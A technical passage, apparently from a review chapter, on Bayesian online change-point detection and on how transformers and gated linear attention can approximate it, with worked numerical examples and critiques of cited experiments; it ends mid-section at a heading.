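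With a constant hazard rate of 0.1, the reset message is always the same fraction of the total, so the posterior probability of run length 0 is exactly 0.1 after every observation, however surprising. A change therefore can't be detected by checking whether that probability rises. Evidence of a change appears a few steps later, as higher probability on short run lengths.

The hazard rate in this example is constant, but the recursion can use one that varies with run length without extra computation, since it already tracks the run length. If tasks can also recur, the predictor needs a probability for each pair of task and run length. The model is then a hidden semi-Markov model, in which each state has its own distribution of durations. Agudelo-España, Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2019) point out in *Bayesian Online Prediction of Change Points* that Adams and MacKay's model is the special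 case with a single state.

They also use the run-length posterior to forecast when the current segment will end. One of their motivations is sleep research, where a sound played to a sleeper helps only during a particular phase of the slow brain wave. If the hazard rate $h$ is constant, the data can't improve this forecast, because the probability that exactly $l$ more observations remain is always $h(1-h)^l$. If the rate varies, the forecast can depend on the data. In the design of Dudley and colleagues, for example, a predictor that has seen fourteen pairs and is sure the task has not switched can conclude that the switch will come within the next six.

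### Keeping the cost down

Each observation adds a possible run length to track, so the computation per step grows in proportion to the length of the context, and the total computation grows with its square. For coins, each run length needs only a count of heads and a count of tails. Adams and MacKay rely on segment models of this kind, where a few running sums summarize the data. Other segment models need a separate copy for every possible starting point. A language model used as the segment model would need a separate pass over every stretch of text that ends at the current position.

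Most run lengths soon have negligible weight. Adams and MacKay suggest dropping the tail of the distribution once its total probability falls below a threshold such as $10^{-4}$. The average computation per step is then on the order of the expected run length, though the worst case still grows with the context. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Online Changepoint Detection on a Budget*, keep a fixed number of run lengths and evict the least probable one at each step. After the eight heads above, that would be run length 5, which has a probability of only 0.03. They report stable results with as few as ten run lengths. On several datasets their version also had a lower error than the original algorithm, but it tuned the segment model automatically too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of eviction.

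A third approach fixes in advance how long each run is kept. In *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (György, Linder and Lugosi, 2011), a run that starts at position $s$ is kept for a time proportional to the largest power of 2 that divides $s$. In the setting that keeps the fewest runs, only those that started at 32, 48, 56 and 60 remain at position 60. The number of runs kept grows with the logarithm of the context length. The drawback is that when a segment starts at a position not divisible by a large power of 2, such as 33, the predictor has to restart at 34, 36, 40 and 48, learning the same task again each time.

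### Priors that need no hazard rate

The method still needs a hazard rate. Adams and MacKay set it by hand to 1/250 for the drilling data and for daily stock returns, and to 1/1000 for weekly counts of coal-mining disasters. Researchers in data compression developed priors that avoid this choice. Their work applies directly to prediction, because a predictor's total log loss in bits is the length to which it can compress the sequence.

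Genewein and colleagues use two such methods as reference predictors for networks. One is LIN, which Frans Willems published in 1996. It averages over all segmentations and applies the KT estimator within each segment. After a run of $r$ observations, the hazard rate is

$$H(r) = \frac{1}{2r}$$

so a task becomes less likely to end the longer it has lasted. This is the KT estimator applied to the switches themselves: after a long row of steps without a switch, the estimated probability of one at the next step is small. Half of all segments under this prior last for a single observation, yet 5.6% last for more than 100. György and colleagues index the same prior one step later, with $1/(2(r+1))$. LIN takes time proportional to $n^2$ for a sequence of $n$ observations and memory proportional to $n$.

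The other method comes from Veness, White and colleagues (2012), in *Partition Tree Weighting*. Partition Tree Weighting, or PTW, considers only segmentations that arise from repeated halving. For a sequence of up to $2^d$ observations,

$$\text{PTW}_d(o_{1:n}) = \tfrac12\,\rho(o_{1:n}) + \tfrac12\,\text{PTW}_{d-1}(\text{first half})\;\text{PTW}_{d-1}(\text{second half})$$

Here $\rho$ is the probability that the segment model, again the KT estimator, gives to the stretch as a whole. With probability 1/2 the stretch has no change; otherwise it has a change at the midpoint, and each half repeats the choice. Under this prior, a sequence of 256 symbols has a change at the midpoint with probability 1/2 and at each quarter point with probability 1/4, and it has four changes on average. This restricted family still contains 458,330 segmentations for 32 symbols, but the recursion handles all of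 them in time proportional to $n \log n$ and memory proportional to $\log n$.

We can bound the regret of both by noting that a weighted sum of probabilities is at least as large as any one of its terms. The log loss of the average therefore exceeds that of any segmentation by at most the negative logarithm of that segmentation's prior weight. Learning the bias of each segment's coin adds further loss, which for the KT estimator is at most $\tfrac12\log_2 s + 1$ bits over $s$ observations.

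For LIN, multiplying out the hazard rates shows that the prior adds about $\tfrac32\log_2 s + 1.8$ bits for each completed segment of length $s$, and about $\tfrac12\log_2 s + 0.8$ bits for the last one. Including what learning adds, the total for a completed segment is roughly $2\log_2 s + 3$ bits. György and colleagues print a smaller bound on the prior's contribution, $\tfrac12 \ln s + \ln 2$ for every segment, which cannot be right. For two segments of length 30, the bound is 4.8 nats (units of natural logarithm), but their own definition of the prior gives 7.3. The bound omits the information needed to specify where the first segment ended.

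György and colleagues cite a result that, for any method, the worst-case regret grows at least in proportion to the number of segments times $\log n$. PTW's bound grows with the number of segments times $(\log n)^2$, because a segment that does not fit the halving scheme is split into as many as $\log_2 n + 1$ pieces, and PTW must estimate the coin's bias separately in each piece.

The next table gives the losses of these four methods on thirty 1s followed by thirty 0s, and on thirty-two 1s followed by twenty-eight 0s. All four use the KT estimator within segments. The losses for the last three are upper bounds, each computed from a single well-chosen segmentation.

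| Method | Time | Memory | Log loss in bits, change after 30 | Log loss in bits, change after 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change allowed | $n$ | constant | 63 | 63 |
| Run-length recursion, hazard rate 0.01 | $n^2$ | $n$ | 14 | 14 |
| LIN | $n^2$ | $n$ | 19 | 19 |
| PTW | $n \log n$ | $\log n$ | 20 | 10 |

For PTW, position 32 is the midpoint of a stretch of 64, so a change there takes few bits to encode. A boundary after 30 would require six segments and 24 bits in total. Putting the boundary at 32 instead leaves two 0s on the wrong side but takes only 20 bits, the figure in the table. The general bound of Veness and colleagues is 58 bits here, hardly better than ignoring the change, so a direct calculation is far more informative at the length of a typical prompt.

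The hazard rate of 0.01 does well here because it suits the sequence. Over 60,000 symbols without any change, allowing for a switch could increase its total log loss by up to 870 bits, compared with 9 for LIN and 1 for PTW.

In simulations with random change points, Veness and colleagues found that PTW clearly outperformed its competitors when there were few segments, but a method by György and colleagues did slightly better when there were many. Veness and colleagues also put the estimators inside a compression program and ran it on the Calgary Corpus, a standard collection of files. On a file of geophysical data, PTW used 4.20 bits per byte and the plain KT estimator used 4.38. On a book, both used 2.17. The compressor kept separate statistics for each preceding context, which may already have accounted for much of the variation in the text.

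### Discounting old evidence

A shortcut that takes much less computation is to keep one estimate and multiply the old evidence by a discount factor γ before adding each new observation. This method stores no run lengths and does not estimate where a change might have occurred. Veness and colleagues include a KT estimator with decaying counts in their comparison and call it a heuristic. On the geophysical file it used 4.30 bits per byte, which falls between the results for the plain estimator and PTW.

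"Discounting" can mean two different operations. Suppose the belief about a coin is a Beta($a$, $b$) distribution, whose density is proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$ and whose mean is $a/(a+b)$. Discounting the counts gives

$$\text{Beta}(a, b) \;\to\; \text{Beta}(\gamma a,\; \gamma b)$$

Tempering raises the density to the power γ and rescales it, which gives

$$\text{Beta}(a, b) \;\to\; \text{Beta}(\gamma(a-1)+1,\; \gamma(b-1)+1)$$

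After eight heads from a uniform prior, the belief about the coin's probability of heads is Beta(9, 1), with a mean of 0.9. One step with γ = 0.9 gives Beta(8.1, 0.9) if both counts are multiplied by γ, and Beta(8.2, 1) if the density is tempered (raised to the power γ and renormalized). The difference is negligible after one step, but it grows. After ten steps without new observations, shrinking the counts gives Beta(3.1, 0.35), whose mean is still 0.90, while tempering gives Beta(3.8, 1), whose mean is 0.79.

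Tempering gradually restores the uniform prior, while count discounting preserves the mean but keeps increasing the spread. Once both parameters fall below 1, the density concentrates near 0 and 1. This amounts to a belief that the coin almost always lands the same way, which is a strange conclusion to draw from a lack of evidence. To forget towards another prior Beta($a_0$, $b_0$), one can replace $a$ with $\gamma a + (1-\gamma)a_0$ and $b$ with $\gamma b + (1-\gamma)b_0$. Tempering is the case where $a_0 = b_0 = 1$.

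The choice matters even when observations arrive at every step. With γ = 0.9, the discounted counts settle at a total of 10, while tempering settles at 12 because the uniform prior's two imaginary flips are never discounted. For a coin with a 0.75 chance of heads, the discounted counts give an average estimate of 0.75 and the tempered density gives 0.71. Anyone comparing a network with "the discounted predictor" needs to say which one they mean, because the 0.04 difference could otherwise be mistaken for a property of the network.

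### The trade-off in choosing γ

Take a coin that has long had a 0.75 chance of heads and then changes to 0.25. With discounted counts, the average estimate $k$ flips after the change is

$$0.25 + 0.5\,\gamma^k$$

The estimate crosses one half when $\gamma^k = 0.5$. While the true probability of heads $p$ stays constant, the estimate fluctuates with variance $p(1-p)(1-\gamma)/(1+\gamma)$.

| γ | Effective memory | Flips until the average estimate crosses one half | Standard deviation while the coin is stable |
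|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 7 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 14 | 0.07 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 34 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 0.03 |

Effective memory, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is the total weight of all past observations. It somewhat understates how much data the estimate uses, because old flips still contribute a little. At γ = 0.9 the effective memory is 10 flips, but the estimate is only as noisy as a plain average of 19. The crossing takes about 0.69 times the effective memory, and full adjustment takes much longer. The average estimate needs 22 flips to come within 0.05 of the new value at γ = 0.9, and 114 at γ = 0.98.

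Which γ is better depends on how often the coin changes. The noise adds about 0.04 bits of log loss per flip at γ = 0.9 and 0.007 at γ = 0.98. Each change adds about 4 bits at γ = 0.9 and 19 at γ = 0.98. Compared with γ = 0.98, γ = 0.9 therefore adds 15 fewer bits per change but 0.033 more per flip, so its total loss is lower if the coin changes more often than about once in 450 flips.

Discounting suits gradual drift best. If a quantity follows a random walk and the observations carry Gaussian noise, the exact Bayesian filter converges to this kind of exponential weighting. For jumps, discounting is only a rough substitute for the exact filter. In the earlier example with tasks A and B, it multiplies the log odds by γ at each step. After a long run of 1s with γ = 0.98, the odds reach about $4^{50}$ to 1, far above the switching filter's maximum. It then takes about 34 contrary symbols to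 bring the odds back to even, compared with three for the switching filter with a hazard rate of 0.01.

The number 34 is the same as for the changing coin, although a symbol from task A or B carries more information than a flip of that coin. Recovery time under discounting depends on γ and the length of the earlier stretch, but hardly on how clear the new evidence is.

The effective memory of a run-length posterior, by contrast, adjusts to the data. In the example with eight heads, the average run length grows to 6.1 by the last head, then falls to 4.5, 3.4 and 3.2 with the three tails. Under discounting with γ = 0.9, the total weight is 5.7 after the heads and rises to 6.1, 6.5 and 6.9 over the same tails, because it depends only on the number of flips. In a long stable stretch, the average run length keeps growing and the run-length estimate becomes more precise, while the discounted estimate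 stays as noisy after a thousand flips as after fifty because its effective memory has a fixed limit.

### Outliers

Dropping old evidence quickly is a weakness when a single observation is misleading. With coins the damage is limited, because no flip is very improbable. In the example, the first tail raises the predicted probability of a tail from 0.17 to 0.40, and a head on the next flip lowers it only to 0.29. It takes a few more heads to undo the effect of the one tail.

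A faulty reading can do far more harm when measurements are on a continuous scale. Suppose that readings have a standard deviation of 1 and that a long stable stretch has fixed their mean at 0. The hazard rate is 0.01, and the prior for a new segment's mean has a standard deviation of 10. A faulty sensor then produces a 6. The density of this reading is about $6 \times 10^{-9}$ under the current segment and 0.033 under a new one. Even with the hazard rate factored in, the odds for a change are 55,000 to 1.

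When the sensor recovers, the next reading is 0 again, and the recursion makes a second change about 55 times as probable as a return to the old segment. One bad reading has produced two false change points, and the predictor has to re-estimate a mean it had already estimated. Pruning makes the error permanent, because the old run's probability after the outlier is below $10^{-4}$, low enough for the threshold that Adams and MacKay suggest to remove it.

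Including outliers in the segment model fixes this. If each reading has a 1% chance of being a stray value with the same broad spread as a new segment, the current segment gives the 6 a density of about 0.0003. That is about equal to the hazard rate times the new segment's density, so the odds of a change are roughly even. The next reading then distinguishes a stray value from a real change, which means the predictor needs one more observation to detect real changes. Agudelo-España and colleagues mention another version of the algorithm that is made robust with β-divergences, measures of fit that give less influence to very improbable observations.

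A conversation can also contain outliers, such as a pasted error message or a single off-topic remark. A predictor that assumes fresh tasks and no outliers would treat each outlier as the end of the user's request.

### A wrong hazard rate

In the coin example, lowering the hazard rate from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the odds of a change from 0.56 to 0.05 after one tail, from 2.04 to 0.19 after two, and from 6.11 to 0.56 after three. A change becomes more likely than not at the fourth tail instead of the second. Underestimating the hazard rate by a factor of ten therefore delays detection by two flips, which seems mild.

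Over a long context, however, the error adds up. Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, analyze predictors that switch among a finite set of known sources. If $\hat\alpha$ is the switching rate that fits the sequence best in hindsight and $\alpha$ is the one in use, the extra loss over $t$ observations is at most

$$(t-1)\,\left[\hat\alpha \log\frac{\hat\alpha}{\alpha} + (1-\hat\alpha)\log\frac{1-\hat\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right]$$

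If the best rate is 0.01 and the predictor uses 0.1, the bound on the loss is 0.10 bits per observation, or about 100 bits over a thousand observations. If the predictor uses 0.001, the bound is 0.02 bits per observation, or about 20 bits over a thousand. By this measure, it is safer to set a low rate ten times too low than ten times too high. But a rate of exactly zero, as in the fixed-task account, makes the bound infinite.

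With a well-chosen rate, the regret grows only with the logarithm of the length for a fixed number of switches. Koolen and de Rooij restate a bound for this too, from earlier work by Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth. In the example with tasks A and B it comes to 9.3 bits, and the switching filter's actual regret was 7.7. (Their rate is the probability of a redraw, here 0.02.)

A predictor can avoid the penalty for a badly chosen rate by learning the rate from the context, as in the model of Wilson and colleagues, or by using a prior such as LIN's. György and colleagues also list a rate of $1/t$ at step $t$, which suits sequences with a few changes in total. If a user changes the subject at a steady pace, this rate would eventually be too low and would keep falling.

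### A wrong segment model

The recursion counts departures from the segment model as changes of task, even when the task has not changed. Wang and colleagues found this when they ran it on a company's firewall log with a Gaussian segment model. They first used default values for the prior, then set its mean and spread from the first few data points. With the second prior, the number of detected changes fell from 15 to 3 in the hourly data for one series, which had 360 points, and from 1,280 to 86 in the minute-by-minute data. They describe the extra detections as false positives. Most of them probably were, but nobody had marked the true changes in the log, so the second prior may also have missed some real changes.

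A segment model can be wrong about the form of change as well as scale. If a coin's bias drifts slowly but the model holds it constant within each segment, the recursion will split the drift into a series of short segments. Koolen and de Rooij treat this case with a model in which the parameter is more likely to jump to a nearby value than to a distant one.

The assumption that observations are independent is the most doubtful one for text, because each word depends on the words before it. A source that tends to repeat its last symbol could easily produce eight heads followed by three tails without any change of task, since the sequence contains nine repetitions and only one alternation. The probability of the eleven flips is 0.0029 under the model with independent flips and a hazard rate of 0.1. It is 0.0045 under a single repeating source with a uniform prior on its probability of repeating.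 The sequence that gave odds of 6 to 1 for a change is therefore slightly more probable under a source that never changed.

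## What a transformer can compute about a change point

The methods in the previous section process observations one at a time and keep a list of run lengths. A transformer instead has a fixed number of layers and can use the whole context at each prediction. Dudley and colleagues prove that a transformer can average over an unknown change point in a simple case, two linear regressions with one switch between them. They do this by constructing the network layer by layer. Their formula for the weights contains a mistake that is easy to fix. The proof does not show whether training produces such a network, but their experiments partly answer that question.

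### Running sums and subtraction

Each label $y_i$ is a weighted sum of the coordinates of $x_i$ plus Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The weights are $w_1$ up to the change point and $w_2$ after it. Both are drawn independently from a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance $1/\lambda$ in each coordinate. The network must predict $y_t$ from $x_t$ and the $t-1$ pairs before it.

If the change came after pair $k$, only pairs $k+1$ to $t-1$ carry information about $w_2$. The best estimate is then ridge regression, which is least squares with a pull towards zero:

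$$\mu_k = \left(\lambda I + \frac{A_k}{\sigma^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{b_k}{\sigma^2}, \qquad A_k = \sum_{i=k+1}^{t-1} x_i x_i^\top, \quad b_k = \sum_{i=k+1}^{t-1} x_i y_i$$

The Bayesian prediction averages over the candidates, $\sum_k \alpha_k\, x_t^\top \mu_k$, where $\alpha_k$ is the posterior probability that the change came after pair $k$.

Suppose every input is 1, so that the weight is the expected label, and let $\lambda = \sigma^2 = 1$. The labels so far are 2, 2, 2, 2, −2, −2, so the running sum of $x_i y_i$ is 2, 4, 6, 8, 6, 4. For a change after pair 4, subtracting the running sum at pair 4 from the last one gives 4 − 8 = −4, and the estimate is −4/(1 + 2), or about −1.33. The same list of running sums gives the sum for any other candidate segment with one subtraction.

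The construction does this in four layers. The first has one attention head, which computes at each position a weighted average of information from that position and earlier ones. Its query and key matrices are set to zero, so it weights all these positions equally and returns a running average. A small feed-forward network (an MLP) then multiplies the average by the position number. In the example, the average at pair 4 is 2, and 4 × 2 gives the running sum of 8. This step requires the position number as an input, and the construction also assumes that each token already contains the products $x_i x_i^\top$ and $x_i y_i$.

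In the second layer, one head for each candidate change point $k$ copies the running sums at position $k$ to the position where the model makes its prediction. Another head copies the latest sums there, and an MLP subtracts the sums at $k$ from them. The third and fourth layers use only MLPs, which approximate the estimates, the weights and the final average.

A head can copy from position $k$ only if its attention score peaks there. When positions are given as plain numbers, Dudley and colleagues suggest using the product $kj$ as the score for position $j$, but this product is largest at the last position. If each token also includes $j^2$, the score can be $2kj - j^2$, which peaks at $j = k$.

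A theorem guarantees that for any error $\epsilon > 0$ there is a transformer whose prediction lies within $\epsilon$ of the Bayesian average, for every context up to a fixed length with bounded inputs and labels. Higher accuracy requires wider MLPs. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so the guarantee doesn't cover rare extreme labels.

### The weight of each candidate

The posterior probability of a candidate change point depends on how probable all the pairs are under that candidate. Dudley and colleagues include only the pairs after the candidate, arguing that the terms for the earlier pairs cancel when the weights are normalized. Those terms don't cancel, because the number of pairs assigned to the old task depends on the candidate, rising from four to five when the change point moves from after pair 4 to after pair 5. The full proof in their appendix uses the same formula.

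Let $P_k$ and $q_k$ be the running sums of $x_i x_i^\top$ and $x_i y_i$ up to pair $k$, and $\pi_k$ the prior probability of the candidate. Up to a constant that is the same for all candidates, the correct log weight is

$$\begin{aligned}\log \alpha_k = \log \pi_k &- \tfrac12 \log\det\!\left(I + \tfrac{P_k}{\lambda\sigma^2}\right) - \tfrac12 \log\det\!\left(I + \tfrac{A_k}{\lambda\sigma^2}\right) \\ &+ \tfrac{1}{2\sigma^4}\left[\, q_k^\top\left(\lambda I + \tfrac{P_k}{\sigma^2}\right)^{-1} q_k + b_k^\top\left(\lambda I + \tfrac{A_k}{\sigma^2}\right)^{-1} b_k \right]\end{aligned}$$

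The bracketed term raises a candidate change point's score when the two regressions explain the labels well, and the determinants lower the score when the regressions are more flexible. The printed formula omits $\sigma^2$ from the determinant, which matters unless the noise variance is 1.

In the example, the noise variance is 1, so the omitted pairs account for the whole difference between the two sets of weights.

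| Change after pair | Estimate for the new task | Correct weight | Weight from the printed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.002 | below 0.001 |
| 3 | −0.50 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| 4 | −1.33 | 0.975 | 0.189 |
| 5 | −1.00 | 0.007 | 0.810 |

The printed formula favors a change after pair 5 because that candidate has to fit only one label. Its weights also depend on the unit of measurement. If the labels are recorded in a unit ten times as large, so that they read 0.2 and −0.2, and the noise and prior shrink to match, the printed weight on pair 4 rises from 0.19 to 0.66, even with the determinant corrected. The correct weight does not change.

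The theorem still holds after the correction, because the second layer already brings $P_k$ and $q_k$ to the position of the prediction, so the right weights need no further attention heads. The right weights also don't require the sum of squared labels after the change, which Dudley and colleagues call essential. When both segments are included, the squared labels add up to the same total for every candidate and drop out.

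The candidate set also omits the possibility that the task hasn't changed yet, because it contains only past changes. In their regression test, the task changes after pair 12, and the training range for the change point is 10 to 20. When the network predicts label 12, the only past candidates are changes after pairs 10 and 11. A predictor restricted to these could use at most pair 11, although all eleven pairs come from the current task. Adding the candidate "no change yet", with a prior probability of 9/11 here, fixes this. Its estimate uses the running sums over the whole context, which the network already has.

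### How many heads the construction needs

When the change point is known, one head is enough. It can average over only the pairs after the change, and the network doesn't need to compute any weights. If only a range is known, the second layer needs one head for each position in the range and one more for the latest sums, so a range from 10 to 20 takes twelve heads. With no information about the change point, the number of heads grows in proportion to $t$, with 999 candidates at the thousandth pair. The width also grows, because each candidate requires about $d^2$ numbers for $d$ inputs.

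These counts are upper limits from one particular design. Dudley and colleagues don't show that a network with fewer heads must fail, and one sufficiently wide head could average over all the candidates. The weights of an attention head are positive and sum to one, just like posterior probabilities. If the score at position $k$ approximates the log weight of candidate $k$, the head averages over candidates with roughly the right weights. An attention score is a sum of products, each with one factor from the query position and one from the key position. With enough products, it can approximate any continuous function of the running sums at the two positions, and the log weight is such a function. The estimates can be split into products in the same way.

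Outside regression, Chen, Ito and Imaizumi prove in *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* that transformers can approximate strategies for changing environments.

### Trained networks and their reference predictors

The theorem proves that suitable weights exist, but not whether gradient descent finds them. To test this, Dudley and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers on the thirty-pair sequences described earlier. They then tested the networks on 5,000 sequences and averaged the squared error at each step. They fixed the change point at 12 in these sequences so that a network could not do well just by guessing the middle of the range.

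Each network was compared with a reference predictor that had the same information. For the network that was given the change point in advance, the reference was ridge regression on the pairs from the current task. For the network that was given only the range of possible change points, it was the Bayesian average over those candidates. Both networks' predictions were close to those of their references.

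The two matches differ in strength. The Bayesian prediction $\hat y^B$ is the mean of the label given the context, so for any other predictor $\hat y$

$$E(\hat y - y)^2 - E(\hat y^B - y)^2 = E(\hat y - \hat y^B)^2$$

A predictor's average squared error exceeds the optimal predictor's by the average squared distance between their predictions, so a network that matches the optimal error must make nearly the same predictions. This holds only if the reference predictor is optimal for the test sequences. Ridge regression with a known change at 12 is optimal when the change always comes at 12, so the matching errors are strong evidence that the network makes nearly the same predictions. The average over candidate change points is optimal when they are spread over 10 to 20, but not necessarily when the change always comes at 12. In that test, the network and the average could have similar errors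 and still disagree on individual sequences. Comparing their predictions on each sequence, or testing on the training range of change points, would show whether their predictions match.

The reported error at the switch is hard to reconcile with the set-up. Networks without advance notice had errors almost ten times the "baseline", which appears to mean the error of a network that has no observations of the new task. But if the old and new weight vectors are drawn independently with mean zero, predicting with the old weights gives at most twice the expected squared error of predicting 0. Either the experiment differed from its description or "baseline" means something else.

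The "no information" network was told nothing about the change point, but it could learn the range from its training data. Dudley and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the network as equivalent to the one that was told the range. They therefore never tested the case in which the construction needs on the order of $t$ heads. Testing a network with the change after pair 5 would show how firmly it has learned the range. A Bayesian predictor with the training prior would assign such a change zero probability and treat the first ten pairs as one task regardless of the labels.

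In the sign-reversal variant described earlier, the trained network learned to reuse evidence from before the switch, which the construction doesn't do. The construction assumes that the tasks are independent and discards the old evidence after a known switch. The experiments compared only outputs, so they don't show whether any of the networks compute running sums and subtract them.

Dudley and colleagues repeated the comparison with linear dynamical systems. Each sequence has 40 states, and each state is the previous state multiplied by a matrix, plus noise. The matrix changes once, between steps 15 and 25 in training and at step 17 in the test. Estimating each row of the matrix is a separate regression problem with the previous state as the input, but successive inputs are no longer independent. Similarly to the earlier results, the network without any signal tracked a Bayesian average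 over change points and needed several steps to recover, while the network given the change point throughout matched a reference given the same information.

### Forecasts around a known date

A forecaster who knows the date of a policy change can pass it to a pretrained model as an extra input, without retraining. Dudley and colleagues tried this with Thai infectious disease data from 1980 to 2021. They cut the data into episodes of 30 time steps, each with one policy change. The model forecast the next three values in one episode, using the earlier part of that episode and all the other episodes as context. Every version of the extra input encoded whether the policy was expected to raise or lower cases, and two versions also encoded the distance to the change.

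Including the distance to the change reduced the error by about 25% for forecasts made shortly before the change. Those forecasts extend past the change, and without the date the model continues the old trend. After the change, the advantage faded as new data came in. Because the gain comes from marking the change, it is little evidence of how well the model detects an unmarked one.

In a smaller-scale application to finance, adding the number of business days to or from the nearest Federal Reserve announcement as an input lowered the average error of next-day forecasts for both the US federal funds rate and the S&P 500 index.

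### Gates as discount factors

The construction needs access to the running sums at many earlier positions. Linear attention, which takes less compute than standard attention, keeps only the latest sum. Its memory is a matrix $S$, and each token adds the outer product of its value vector $v_i$ and key vector $k_i$ to $S$. In the regression example, this memory is equivalent to the running sum of $x_i y_i$. The network does not keep the sum at pair 4, so it cannot subtract that sum later.

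Gated linear attention multiplies the memory by a gate before each addition:

$$S_i = \gamma_i S_{i-1} + v_i k_i^\top$$

If the gate is constant, it is the discount factor from the previous section. With γ = 0.5 and the labels 2, 2, 2, 2, −2, −2, the memory takes the values 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75, −0.125 and −2.06. Dividing the last value by the total weight of 1.97 gives an average of −1.05. The plain average is 0.67, which still has the sign of the old task. Several recurrent language models, including Mamba-2 and RWKV-6, use gates of this kind.

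*Learning to Remember, Learn, and Forget in Attention-Based Models* (2026) interprets the gate as the tempering described in the previous section, but with the model's own prior instead of the uniform one. The power, $1 - 1/N_t$, plays the role of γ, so $N_t$ is the effective memory, which may depend on the input.

### Gated attention under drift

Qin and colleagues analyze this mechanism for tasks that drift. Their regression weights follow the autoregressive process introduced earlier, with drift coefficient ρ. The inputs are independent Gaussian draws, and the labels have no noise. (They write γ for the drift coefficient ρ and λ for the discount factor γ.) A single layer with a constant gate can make the prediction

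$$\hat y_{n+1} = x_{n+1}^\top M \sum_{i=1}^{n} \gamma^{\,n+1-i}\, y_i x_i$$

The matrix $M$ comes from training and stays the same for every prompt. Ridge regression computes a new inverse from each prompt's inputs, so the layer can only approximate ridge regression.

Qin and colleagues prove that training converges to the best possible $M$, assuming gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps, infinitely many training prompts, ρ below 1 and a particular kind of small initialization. In experiments, a random initialization worked as well. But the discount factor γ is not trained. They describe the gate as a "learnable recency bias", yet they fix γ in advance in the theorem, and in the experiments they tried a range of values and marked the best. The result therefore shows that training makes good use of a given discount factor, but leaves open whether training would find one.

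They conclude that the best γ is usually below 1, and that it equals the drift coefficient ρ in two limiting cases with many inputs. It is smaller with fewer inputs. The next table shows the errors their formula gives for ten inputs and 100 examples, as percentages of the error from always predicting 0. The spread of the regression weights is held constant.

| ρ | Best γ | Error with the best γ | Error with γ = 1 | Error of the exact Bayesian filter |
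|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.79 | 84% | 99% | at most 79% |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 66% | 92% | at most 52% |
| 0.975 | 0.93 | 53% | 79% | at most 34% |

At ρ = 0.95, the best effective memory is 10 examples, and it would rise to 20 with an infinite number of inputs. With more inputs, each example is a noisier guide to the weights, so averaging over more examples helps. The last column is for the Kalman filter, which tracks the uncertainty in each direction of the weight vector. A fixed $M$ can't do that, which accounts for the rest of the gap. *Gated KalmaNet* (2025) partly closes it with a layer that solves a ridge regression for each context, using exponentially decaying weights with learned decay factors.

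In Qin and colleagues' experiments, stacking several gated layers lowered the error further. They suggest that each layer follows changes on its own timescale, but have no proof. They also report that a single layer outperformed two standard adaptive filters, least mean squares and recursive least squares. That comparison favours the network, because they chose the best γ for the network at each drift rate but left the filters' settings fixed. Recursive least squares ran with a discount factor of 0.98, an effective memory of 50 steps, even at ρ = 0.85, where the correlation between old and new weights halves about every four steps. Its error there was 0.37, about the same as always predicting 0, which would give about 0.36 if the inputs have unit variance.

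Qin and colleagues also replaced the attention in GPT-2 with linear attention, with and without a gate, and trained both versions to classify the sentiment of reviews and the logical relation between two sentences using examples in the prompt. The gated version with γ = 0.9 was more accurate on both tasks. They attribute the improvement to changes over time in real-world data, but the task in these prompts never changes. If the gate acts on every token, a word 50 tokens back keeps only 0.5% of its weight within a layer, so the improvement may come from attention to nearby words.

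### Gates that respond to a marker

A constant γ forgets at a fixed rate, whereas a gate that depends on the input can stay open during a segment and close at its end. *Gating is Weighting* (Li, Tarzanagh and colleagues, 2025) studies prompts made of several segments, each with its own regression task, followed by a query whose task is correlated with theirs to varying degrees. The paper shows that one gated layer performs one step of gradient descent on a weighted squared error, in which each example's weight is the product of all the gates after it.

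When segments have equal length, their tasks are uncorrelated with each other, and inputs have unit variance, the best weight for a segment is proportional to the correlation between its task and the query's. If the correlations are 0.2 for the first segment and 0.8 for the second, a gate of 0.25 between the segments gives the right ratio of weights. The table shows the expected squared error, calculated from the paper's formulas, for two segments of 50 noise-free examples with ten inputs each. Always predicting 0 gives an error of 10.

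| Correlation with the first and second task | No gate | One gate for the whole memory | Separate gates for parts of the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 5.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 5.9 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 1 and 0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 1.8 |

In the top row, the task switches completely to an unrelated one, and the gate removes most of the error. In the bottom row, the query belongs to the first task, and a single gate doesn't help. Its values lie between 0 and 1, and anything it does to the second segment also affects the first, so older examples can never weigh more than newer ones. Separate gates avoid this problem because the network can store the two tasks in different parts of its memory and erase only one.

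Li and colleagues trained networks on such prompts, and the networks' errors matched the predicted optima. They also proved that the best weighting is unique up to scale under a condition on the inputs and task correlations, but they did not prove that training reaches it. Their analysis covers layers with a restricted form of weight matrix.

All of this depends on delimiters. Each segment ends with a distinct delimiter token, and the correlations are the same in every training prompt, so the gate can learn a fixed response to each delimiter. The trained networks did worse without delimiters. In a single layer, the gate depends only on the current token, so it can't detect whether an input-label pair contradicts earlier ones.

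A second layer could act as a simple detector of unmarked switches. In the multi-layer construction of Li and colleagues, each layer replaces each example's label with the prediction error, the difference between the label and the value predicted from the earlier examples. A gate in the next layer could close when that error is large. It would also close at an outlier, so it would make the same mistake as the predictors in the previous section that treat every surprise as a change of task. Neither Li and colleagues nor Qin and colleagues tested whether training produces such a gate.

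## What networks learn when trained on hidden task switches

Training can produce a switch detector even if nobody labels the switches. For example, a network might learn to predict the next symbol on millions of new sequences from tasks A and B, with a hazard rate of 0.01. When a training sequence starts with a long run of 1s, the next symbol is another 1 in 79.2% of cases, slightly below task A's 80%, because the task has occasionally just switched. The network minimizes log loss by predicting exactly that share. With a hazard rate of 0.1, the share would be 72.3%, so the frequencies the network has to match depend on the hazard rate even though the network never observes it.

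### Why log loss favours the Bayesian mixture

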